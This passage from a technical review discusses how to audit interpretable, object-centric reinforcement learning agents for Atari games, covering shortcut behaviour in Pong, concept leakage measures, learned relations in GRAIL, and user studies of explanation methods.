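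A pixel network might fail here only because the image looks unfamiliar, as it might when an object is blurred or painted over. With a SCoBot, however, the problem could be how the software handles missing objects. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*) explain that it sets every concept that depends on a missing object to zero. A vertical distance of zero normally means that the paddles are level, so if the software treated the hidden enemy as missing, the agent received a false measurement rather than just losing a cue.

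Freezing the enemy avoids most of these difficulties. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) overwrites the emulator's memory so that the enemy stands still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit it. Every object stays on the screen in a position it could normally occupy. Only the link between enemy and ball changes, and only while the ball approaches the agent. If the enemy freezes at 118 and the ball travels up to 40, an agent that follows the enemy waits near 118 and misses by 78 pixels, while an agent that follows the ball is unaffected.

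A pixel agent trained with PPO scored 16.0 in the normal game and −12.6 against the frozen enemy, where random play scored −20.1. Another PPO agent, trained from the start against the frozen enemy, reached 18.1, so the altered game is not too hard to learn. The few human players scored poorly in both games, with −13.7 in the normal one and −12.2 in the altered one. Blüml and colleagues repeated the test on six pixel agents. Five did much worse against the frozen enemy, including a DQN agent that fell from 19 to −15. The sixth, IMPALA, went from 9 to 6, which is within measurement uncertainty, so the shortcut is common among pixel agents but not inevitable.

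Freezing still produces combinations that are rare in training, such as a high ball with a low enemy, as must any test that separates two correlated cues. Together, the two tests are good evidence that these agents need an enemy that moves with the ball. But both measure scores over whole games, so they don't show which individual moves depend on the enemy. An auditor could investigate this by measuring D in single states, first for a change in the enemy's height and then for a change in the ball's.

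It is also unclear which part of the SCoBot failed. In the results, Delfosse and colleagues label the agents without human guidance as neural baselines, which suggests that the network, rather than the tree, was playing when the enemy disappeared. If so, the tree was a post hoc explanation of that network, and its prediction happened to be right.

The tree came from a different agent with different inputs, so it could suggest what might be wrong with the pixel agents but couldn't explain their behaviour. The evidence came from the intervention. Atrey and colleagues likewise recommended using saliency maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them, but the tree gave a much more specific hypothesis because it identified one named distance instead of three bright objects. An auditor without a tree could have found the fault by hiding each moving object in turn. That would have been quick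 in Pong, which has only three, so a readable agent probably saves more work in a game with dozens of objects and hundreds of relations.

### Removing the enemy from the list

Delfosse and colleagues repair the SCoBot by pruning the enemy from the object list and training the agent on the shortened list. Pruning lets a person delete concepts they consider unnecessary, which can be whole objects, single properties, relational functions, particular pairs of objects, or redundant actions. The pruned agent plays well in both the normal game and the one with the invisible enemy. It scores 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for the agent with the full list, so the enemy's position was not needed for a good score.

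Pruning the enemy's position from the concept list gives a stronger guarantee than retraining alone, because the last stage then cannot respond to that position unless another concept carries the same information, a problem known as leakage. However, comparing the two agents does not isolate the effect of removing the enemy's position, because the pruned list for Pong also lacks colours, orientation, speed and several other concepts.

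Pruning the enemy from the concept list also prevents the agent from using the enemy's position to aim the ball away from it, as a person might. The agent wins instead with steep shots that the enemy struggles to reach. Whoever prunes the list must also know in advance which concepts the task doesn't require. Delfosse and colleagues describe a gentler option: keeping the enemy in the list and giving the agent extra reward for staying level with the ball. They observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the enemy.

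Neither repair strictly requires a readable agent. The PPO agent trained against the frozen enemy received only pixels as input, and it could not have learned to follow an enemy that stood still. The concept list is more convenient because the user can delete an entry instead of building a modified game.

### Changing the reward in Kangaroo and Skiing

The fault in Kangaroo lies in the game's reward. According to the game's manual, the player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns the most points over time, so agents stay there and punch.

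Delfosse and colleagues used the object list to write an extra reward for climbing and for moving along each floor in the direction of the route. The SCoBots guided by this reward completed the level every time. The pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots did not complete it, despite fairly high scores. But only the guided SCoBots received the extra reward, so this comparison doesn't show that the architecture made the correction possible. A program could compute the same reward from the emulator's memory and give it to a pixel agent.

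In Skiing, the agent learns only at the end of a run how many pairs of flags it passed between, so it has trouble connecting that reward with its earlier moves. The first extra reward, based on the horizontal distance to the next two flags, made the agent stop between the flags and stay there. Adding a reward for speed fixed this. The final agent scored −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human and −17,098 for random play. Named concepts make corrections easy to write, but a correction can contain a new mistake, and someone has to watch the agent to notice it.

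### Noisy positions and missing relations

All these agents received almost perfect object lists, because Delfosse and colleagues used a tool called OCAtari to read the objects from the emulator's memory instead of detecting them in the image. To imitate a real detector, they made the tool miss objects with 5% probability and added random errors to each position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Agents trained with this noise did about as well as those trained without it in every game but Kangaroo.

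This is encouraging, but the test used the neural versions of the agents, and a tree may be more fragile. For example, one rule in Skiing turns right when a distance is over 15 pixels. The distance depends on two positions, so its error has a standard deviation of about 4.2 pixels. If the true distance is 17, the measured one falls below 15 about a third of the time, and the tree takes the other branch. A network can respond more gradually. The simulated errors were also random, whereas real detectors tend to fail repeatedly on the same small or unusual objects.

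In another experiment, Delfosse and colleagues removed the relational functions and left only the basic properties of each object. This clearly harmed the neural agents in only one of nine games, Seaquest, but it harmed the trees in six. A network can subtract one height from another in its hidden layers, but each node in this kind of tree only compares a single number with a threshold. A tree that is given relations can check whether the ball is below the paddle with one node. Otherwise it has to divide the screen into bands and check both heights against them, which takes about ten bands at a precision of one paddle height.

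In most of these games, the tree therefore needs the written relations to play well. The relations also limit what the tree can express. Delfosse and colleagues mention Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent has to find its way through a maze, but a list of distances between objects doesn't describe the walls.

### Replacing the emulator with a learned extractor

Grandien and colleagues built a SCoBot that starts from the actual image. Their extractor, SPACE, learns to find objects by reconstructing the screen, as slot attention does, and an additional training method uses motion to help it. A clustering step sorts the objects into classes, and a simple tracker links them between frames. The relational functions are the same as before. In the last stage, they distilled the network into if-then rules with ECLAIRE instead of using a VIPER tree.

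The table gives average scores for the best configuration of the complete system in each game and for the matching versions that use a network or true objects. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Object list | Last stage | Pong (pruned list) | Boxing (full list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator's memory | Network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Emulator's memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned extractor | Network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
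| Learned extractor | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Pong, the learned extractor barely lowers the rule-based agent's score. In Boxing, it lowers the score by nearly 40 points, and Grandien and colleagues consider the extractor too inaccurate for a competitive agent there. Even the Pong result is uncertain. The other three configurations with learned objects and rules had negative scores, meaning they lost on average. Each configuration was trained only once, and each score is an average over five games.

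The rules can also be poor copies of the network. With the full Pong list, which includes the enemy, the networks scored 17.4 using true objects and 16.8 using learned ones, but the rules extracted from them scored 4.8 and −7.6. An auditor who relied on those rules to understand the networks would be studying a much worse player.

Errors in the extractor are especially troublesome for an audit because they don't change the wording of a rule. In Skiing, the extractor labelled many of the trees on the slope as the skier, so "distance from the skier to the flag" could be the distance from a tree to the flag. The software also numbers objects of the same class by their distance from the player, so "monkey 1" may be a different monkey a moment later. This resembles slot swapping, except that the label looks like a stable name.

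In Pong, the extractor often missed the ball. That could give the agent even more reason to rely on the enemy's paddle than it had with the emulator's object list, but Grandien and colleagues did not test this by hiding or freezing the enemy. They also concede that their rule sets are hard to interpret. The sets contain many rules with long conditions, and several rules that recommend different actions can apply at once. The agent then follows the one with the highest confidence.

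Learned concepts can also go wrong when a designer supplies complete rules for how they should behave. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to recognise concepts such as "agent" and "wall" in small grid worlds, using hand-written rules and a few labels for each run. One rule states that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. The network can satisfy this rule by never detecting an agent, so the researchers had to block that solution during training. The resulting concepts matched the true state of the grid much more accurately than those of two other systems, and plans based on them were more reliable. The method addresses the step from pixels to named concepts, which the original SCoBots skipped, but the paper does not test whether a reader can find a fault. The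 method also assumes a fully visible, deterministic world whose rules the designer already knows.

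## When a named concept carries hidden information

Delfosse and colleagues compute a SCoBot's concepts from the emulator's memory with fixed formulas, so "ball height" contains only the height of the ball. A network that learns to produce this number from the screen can also encode other information in it. Suppose that in Pong the ball is 41 pixels from the top of the screen, the enemy's paddle is 70 pixels from the top, and the network reports a ball height of 41.07. An auditor would take the 0.07 for a small measurement error, but it is the enemy's height divided by 1000, which the network has added to the ball's height.

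Suppose the last stage of the agent contains the rule "move down if ball height is above 41.05". While the ball is at 41, the rule applies exactly when the enemy is more than 50 pixels from the top. The enemy's position therefore decides the move, although the rule mentions only the ball. A neural network in the last stage could use the enemy's position at any ball height, by dropping the whole-number part of the ball height and multiplying the rest by 1,000.

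This is leakage, which means that a concept's value carries information its name does not describe. An accuracy check would not catch it, because the reported height is never wrong by more than about a fifth of a pixel. Deleting the enemy from the concept list, which repaired the SCoBot, would not help either. If the auditor corrects 41.07 to 41, a last stage that decodes the decimals will place the enemy at 0, the top of the screen, and may send the paddle there.

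Trained networks are unlikely to use such a tidy code, but they can do something similar with any continuous value. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) credits Mahinpei and colleagues with showing in 2021 that when concepts are probabilities or raw scores, the last stage can use the information they carry about other concepts or the answer.

### Leakage, proxies and reasoning shortcuts

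The Pong agent that followed the enemy's paddle had accurate concepts but relied on the wrong one, using the enemy's height as a proxy for the ball's. A learned concept can also have the wrong meaning. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a model gives correct answers that obey the rules it was given, but attaches the wrong meanings to the symbols in those rules.

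One of their examples is a network that learns to read handwritten digits from only their sums. It sees a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. It can read all four digits correctly, or read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Another example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Its detector can report pedestrians as red lights without causing a wrong decision. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone adds a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

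Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to four causes: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the training loss. More data doesn't necessarily help, since the car's rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike in every image. Labelling the concepts directly helps but is expensive, and they consider finding cheap, effective alternatives an open problem. The grid-world network of Andreoni and colleagues had learned such a shortcut, since it could satisfy a rule about walls by never detecting an agent.

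In Pong, the three faults would look like this:

| Fault | What "ball height" contains | How an auditor could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The ball's height, but the policy uses "enemy height" instead | Change each concept separately and compare the actions |
| Leakage | The ball's height plus a trace of the enemy's | Move only the enemy in the game and see whether "ball height" changes |
| Reasoning shortcut | The enemy's height | Separate ball and enemy in the game and compare "ball height" with the true value |

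The last of these is a real possibility for a concept learned from reward alone, because the two heights are almost perfectly correlated in normal play.

### Measuring leakage

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as surplus accuracy:

Λ = max(ACC_model − ACC_optimal, 0)

ACC_optimal is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that receives only the true concept values. If that predictor is 75% accurate and the model is 90% accurate, then Λ = 0.15, and the model must be using information beyond the true concept values.

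A positive Λ is strong evidence of leakage, but a Λ of zero does little to rule it out. If the true concepts are sufficient for the task, ACC_optimal is already 100%, so no model can exceed it. Pong is close to this case because an agent can play very well without the enemy's position. The leak in the toy example would therefore give Λ = 0. A model that uses leaked information can also fall short of ACC_optimal because of other mistakes. Λ also doesn't identify which concept is leaking. For an agent, return would naturally replace accuracy, but the best return achievable from a given list of concepts is usually unknown.

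Other measures examine the concept values themselves. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare the learned value ĉᵢ of each concept with its true value cᵢ:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here y is the correct answer, H(y) is the uncertainty about it, and the mutual information I measures how much of that uncertainty a concept removes. A similar formula compares pairs of concepts, and would show whether "ball height" reveals more about "enemy height" than the true ball height does. These quantities are hard to estimate. To turn CTL into a training penalty, Moreau and colleagues smooth the concept values with a kernel whose width depends on their spread. For 1,000 ball heights spread evenly over 156 pixels, the kernel would be about 12 pixels wide, far too wide to detect a code in the hundredths place.

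Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage by ranking concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest, which should be least useful. They train one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the learned values, then average the gap between the two as they add more concepts. In their illustration, a model that labels photographs of celebrities as male or female stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". They stress that even accurate concepts can leak. Moreau and colleagues found that well-detected concepts leaked less than poorly detected ones on a set of news articles, so low accuracy may be a useful warning sign, but accuracy alone can't show whether a concept leaks.

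### Why an ordinary bottleneck restricts so little

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the training objective, which rewards each learned value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a single value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

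To measure this, they left some properties of the scene out of the concept list and tested how much more the learned values revealed about those properties than the true concepts do. On MPI3D, a dataset of simple scenes, the task was to identify an object's shape. The listed concepts covered other properties and predicted shape poorly. The omitted properties included the object's horizontal position.

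| Model | Uncertainty about horizontal position removed | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| With a weak penalty on extra information | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| With a strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The concept bottleneck leaked nearly as much information as the network without one. Its 99.9% accuracy clearly reflects surplus information, since two other designs that restrict what reaches the last stage scored 24.2%. The bottleneck also kept information about vertical position that was useless for the task, reducing uncertainty about that position by 7.4%.

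Almudévar and colleagues propose the penalty in the last two rows as a remedy. It pulls each learned value towards a target that depends only on the true concept, and training adds random noise that would obscure any information encoded in the decimals. They argue that the loss of accuracy is not a defect, because that accuracy came from information outside the concepts. The remedy is much less effective on photographs. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the strong penalty lowered the leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

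When a bottleneck is added after training, the concept scores may not track the concepts at all. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study models built by freezing a trained network, converting its activations into concept scores and training a new classifier on the scores. They replaced the learned conversion with random numbers, so the "concepts" meant nothing. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was similar to that of models with the same number of meaningful concepts, because enough random mixtures of the activations preserve the information in them and the classifier can learn to undo the mixing.

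So Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the classifier instead. On synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, they compared the learned classifier with a fixed one that applies the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes.

| Source of the concept scores | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images from the task itself | 100% | 100% |
| Labelled images that look very different | 100% | 21% |
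| Labels from an object-detection model | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier hid the scores' faults because it had adapted to whatever they contained. With 36 classes, the 4% in the last row is barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues use "faithful" more narrowly than usual, to mean that scores match the intended concepts, and they note that unfaithfulness and leakage can each occur without the other.

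Their test should also work on agents. An auditor who has attached a "ball height" readout to a trained pixel agent could feed that number to a simple hand-written rule for following the ball. If the rule plays badly while the agent's own last stage plays well, the label is probably inaccurate.

### A defence of some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list cannot be accurate. He calls leakage benign if, first, the leaked information makes up for what the list lacks and, second, the information about each listed concept stays in a part of the representation that a user can overwrite without destroying the rest. The value 41.07 fails the second condition because correcting the ball's height erases the enemy's. Storing the enemy's position in a separate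 number would satisfy it.

His main experiment uses photographs of birds with only 22 concepts. A model whose last stage learned from true concept values, and so could not exploit leakage, identified 47.61% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 unnamed activations in addition to the 22 concepts reached 73.31%, and detected the concepts almost equally well. This second model responded properly to corrections because its training also penalised wrong answers given after every predicted concept was replaced with its true value.

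Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used to recognise a species. The leaky and non-leaky models shared an average of 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two non-leaky models trained from different random starts. Without the additional training term, the overlap was only 2.01. He concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the non-leaky one and is the better choice.

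The experiment shows convincingly that leakage need not stop people from correcting a model, but it is less reassuring for an auditor. The five largest weights can all belong to named concepts while the unnamed activations contribute more in total, since 500 weights, each a fiftieth the size, add up to twice as much. The 26 percentage points of extra accuracy must have come from something other than the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky model explains no more. But the non-leaky model's last stage uses only the listed concepts, so an auditor can at least account for its less accurate decisions.

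He also sets aside the worry about shortcuts, on the grounds that they affect neural networks in general. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), by contrast, suggests viewing leakage as a form of shortcut learning, in which the model uses a concept differently from a human expert. An agent that kept the enemy's position among 500 unnamed activations could play Pong well and report the ball's height accurately, but its list of concepts would not reveal that it relied on the enemy's position.

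### Which agents are exposed

A fixed formula that computes concepts from a true object list cannot leak hidden information into them. The distance between two paddles does reveal something about the enemy, but an auditor can see that from the concept's name. The main exception is a missing object, for which the SCoBot software reports a zero that looks like an ordinary distance.

If a learned extractor supplies the object list, leakage can enter before the formula is applied. In the earlier slot attention example, the door and the region beside it moved the coin's estimated column from 1 to 1.49, so the error carried information about the coin's surroundings. A slot can hold more leaked information than a single number can, because a slot is a long vector.

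Concepts trained together with the policy are probably the most prone to leakage, since reward then favours any extra information they carry that helps the policy. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites a finding that joint training caused significant leakage in classifiers even with explicitly decorrelated concepts. Leakage in relational designs is an open question. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept bottlenecks, raises the question of whether arranging the concepts as a graph would induce leakage and make the bottleneck pointless.

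Nearly all measurements of leakage so far come from image classifiers, so little is known about how much of it occurs in reinforcement learning agents. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis, studies teams of agents that estimate named concepts before they act. In a game where agents clean a river so that apples will grow, interventions on the concepts showed that one agent relied on its estimates of the nearest pollution and of a teammate's orientation. Disturbing either estimate led to a collision with a third agent. If the "orientation" estimate also encoded the teammate's position, an auditor relying on this result would misidentify the cause of the collision.

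In games, though rarely with photographs, a designer can train the policy on true concept values from the emulator and attach the learned extractor afterwards. This prevents the policy from learning a hidden code, but it also means the policy never learns to handle the extractor's errors. Rounding "ball height" to whole pixels would remove the code in the decimals, though a network could still signal by shifting the height a pixel or two. Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict which concepts can influence which outputs. This limits where leaked information can go, but a permitted connection can still carry it.

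### GRAIL: learning what "left of" means

Fixed formulas avoid leakage, but someone has to write them for each game. In the climbing game Kangaroo, being "left of" a ladder is useful only if the player is also on the same platform. In Seaquest, the player can be left of a diver at any depth. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that learns these relations while it plays.

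The agent's rules are readable, for example "go right if the player is left of a ladder". For each relation, a small network turns the positions of two objects into a truth value between 0 and 1:

v((x₁ − x₂)/W, (y₁ − y₂)/H)

W and H are the width and height of the screen. Reward alone doesn't determine what v means, and an agent could even learn "left" and "right" the wrong way round. Shindo and colleagues therefore used a language model to write a generic version of each relation as program code. During training, they compared the learned relation with this code at 49 × 49 = 2,401 relative positions and penalised disagreement. The penalty can fade over time so the agent can adapt the relation to the game.

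They first trained the rules in simplified games without enemies. These are the average scores, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the language model:

| Source of the relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model's code, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL | 3,625 | 981 |

GRAIL scores nearly as well as the expert relations in both games. In Seaquest, however, relations learned from reward alone also come close, even though nothing keeps their meanings consistent with their names. A good score in Seaquest is therefore not evidence that a relation named "left of" represents one object being to the left of another.

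To check the meanings, Shindo and colleagues draw each relation as a heat map over the player's possible positions. These maps are much more informative than saliency maps because each relation is a function of only two inputs, so a map can display all of it. "Left of ladder" therefore cannot encode the position of a monkey. The object positions come from the emulator's memory, so no information can leak in through an extractor either. A relation can still have the wrong meaning, and the maps showed several such errors. In some Kangaroo agents, "left of ladder" was active for a ladder on a different platform, and "on ladder" favoured the top platform, perhaps because reaching it earns so much reward. These errors typically arose when the penalty was too weak.

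The comparison with the language model's code can't replace this inspection. In Kangaroo, agents reached more goals as their relations moved away from the code, so a large disagreement may reflect a useful adaptation or an error. In Skiing, the learned "left of flag" came to mean left of the flag and slightly uphill, which is sensible for a skier who has to steer early but differs from the literal meaning of the name. Shindo and colleagues judge such cases by eye and don't test whether other people would read the maps the same way.

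In the full games, GRAIL also has a route around its concepts. It mixes the rules with a neural policy that reads the pixels:

π = β · π_neural + (1 − β) · π_rules

A second set of rules influences β, for example by favouring the neural policy when a monkey is close. At β = 0.8, the readable rules supply a fifth of the action probabilities. An auditor therefore has to check β at every step as well as the rules, because even a perfectly learned "left of ladder" concept explains little about a jump that the neural policy chose.

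## How well people can read and use the explanations

Few researchers test explanations such as GRAIL's heat maps on people. A survey by Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). An ideal study would give one group an object-centric agent's own explanation and another group a saliency map for a flat network, then set both groups the same audit task. No published study appears to have done this, but several have addressed parts of the question.

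### Saliency maps and reward bars, 2018 and 2019

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) tested object saliency maps, which score each object by how much the Q-value changes when that object is painted over. Forty people watched clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. The agent's network received the screen plus an extra layer for each kind of object, marking where those objects were. This gave it more information about objects than an ordinary pixel network has, but it had no separate representation for each object.

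In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip twice, then judged whether three saliency maps came from that clip. The wrong maps came from clips with Pac-Man in the same part of the maze but moving differently. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten.

In the second task, the clip stopped just before Pac-Man had to choose a direction. Half of the participants saw three screenshots, and the other half saw three saliency maps. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. With about 20 people in each group, a rough calculation gives a 95% range from 6 points in favour of screenshots to 9 points in favour of maps, so the maps may still have a modest benefit.

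The maps also replaced the screenshots instead of accompanying them, and they didn't show the walls or what each object was. They still helped in some situations. In one trial, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. 75% of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down. The screenshot group did better in another trial.

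Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, came closer to comparing a built-in explanation with a post hoc one. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of the map at each decision. It had a separate network for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones, and chose the action with the highest total:

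Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Q_c is the expected return from reward type c alone. Suppose attacking a fort has an expected return of 80 for damage to enemies and −30 for damage to friends, while attacking a tank has 60 and −5. The totals are 50 and 55, so the agent attacks the tank, and a bar chart of the four numbers shows why. These reward bars display the quantities the agent adds up, although each one comes from an opaque network. Software made the saliency maps post hoc by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring the effect on each bar.

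The 124 participants had never taken an AI course. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing the explanation for that decision, so an explanation could only help with later predictions. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

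Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw reward bars and compared them with the other two, the difference was also significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). These results slightly favour the built-in explanation, the reward bars, but the group that saw both contributed to both comparisons, and Anderson and colleagues don't report a direct test of bars against maps.

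Eight people noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates, and all eight had seen reward bars. The agent expected large penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these estimates while making random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly units, but it stopped making such moves after training. So people without AI training can find a real fault by reading an explanation, though roughly 50 others saw the bars and didn't mention the flaw.

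The explanations were less helpful for prediction. Accuracy varied greatly between situations and did not improve over the 14 decisions. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both tried to take every map and bar into account. Having both explanations added more time per decision than maps alone and bars alone combined.

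### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's goal, which is similar to looking for a shortcut. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, a third for surviving, and the fourth for losing a life quickly. A hundred people saw game situations with explanations and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

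| Explanation | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With saliency maps, people did no better than guessing, and their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. When they felt confident or very confident about an answer based on a map, they were right only 24% of the time. Telling people the agent's next action also helped little, although they rated it almost as highly as the video. The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards.

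The videos worked best, but they show behaviour from training, so they would not reveal a shortcut like the one in CoinRun. All four agents were ordinary DQNs, so the study also doesn't show whether people would understand a structured agent better.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tests more directly whether people can find hidden behaviour. The researchers built driving agents that switch to a different policy after a trigger event, for example from normal driving to trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to pick the trigger from four options and describe how the behaviour changed. Eight used one explanation system and five used another, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

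Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked 70 people to find the cause of an agent's failure. The agent had learned to make coffee in a Minecraft-like world, and the researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent failed or worked inefficiently. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The control group saw a video and four snapshots. The other group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing how the world should have looked for the agent to take the right action.

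A reverse world model produced these pictures. It starts with the desired next state and predicts what came before, whereas an ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The pictures significantly improved people's understanding of the agent's policy. But the cause was always a change in the environment, whereas an auditor may have to distinguish a fault in the extractor from one in the policy. Because the pictures come from a separate network, an auditor should also check that the policy takes the desired action when given each picture.

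*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) addresses one part of the correction task, judging whether an update has worked. Participants gave feedback to an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid, and then assessed the updated policies. An auditor also has to find out what needs correcting.

### Following a rule is not the same as understanding it

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tested whether people could follow a decision tree distilled from a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Fifty people had to work out the tree's action in four situations. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers from a convolutional network, F1 to F16, and none has a known meaning. One path gives "action 7" if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. A person can follow this path correctly without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. Readers can't repeat the task from the published materials, because the questions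 give values only for F2, F4 and F12, while the published tree starts with F13.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes asking people what an agent will do next "according to the explanation". This tests how readable the explanation is, but the agent may not act as the explanation predicts. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, one of the study's distilled decision trees was 83% accurate, so a person who followed it perfectly would still be wrong about roughly one move in six.

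Object-centric designs should have an advantage here because their inputs have names. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. One path through Qian and colleagues' tree for this game amounts to "if the craft is falling fast and not rotating much to one side, fire the main engine". But they tested people only on the Ms. Pac-Man tree. Giving two groups the same tree, with one input labelled "F13" for the first group and "distance to the nearest ghost" for the second, would measure how much the names help.

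### Measuring readability without people

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements that could replace user studies, which are expensive. They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies of four types: linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (where one test can combine several inputs) and small neural networks. They then rewrote the policies as plain Python programs with every operation written out, which they call unfolding. Without this step, policies of the same type tended to take about the same time to run, regardless of their size.

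One of their examples is a linear policy for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The policy computes a score for each of three actions from the car's position p and velocity v:

y₀ = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

y₁ = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

y₂ = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car accelerates to the right. A person can check this with six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons.

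Kohler and colleagues measure two aspects of simulatability. They use the time the program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two efforts can differ widely. For example, a balanced decision tree with 128 leaves has 127 tests, but each decision uses only seven of them.

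Earlier user studies found that people understand decision trees more easily than formulas or neural networks, and that a model's size affects how readable people find it. The timing results agree, since trees were faster than neural networks. By program size, however, neural networks could be simpler than trees with a similar number of parameters. The agreement is also fairly weak support for the method, because it concerns broad rankings from earlier work, much of it on classifiers, and Kohler and colleagues didn't ask anyone to read their programs.

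No type of policy gave the best trade-off between simplicity and reward on every task. A small neural network was best for LunarLander and a tree for Pong, by either measurement. The Pong policies received 20 numbers describing the objects, while Seaquest required 180, and none of the distilled policies solved Seaquest. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how long a program took to choose an action, which suggests that a short object list makes decisions easier to follow.

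But neither measurement reflects what the inputs mean. Renaming "ball height" to "F13" would change a program's size by a few bytes and barely affect its running time. Clear names also don't guarantee that a rule makes sense. Emunds and colleagues reproduce a SCoBot policy for Pong in which one test subtracts the enemy's vertical position from the ball's horizontal position, a difference with no obvious meaning.

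Another common measurement, how often a simple policy agrees with the original network, can mislead. For one LunarLander agent, Qian and colleagues' decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the original return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73% of states and earned 198% of the original return.

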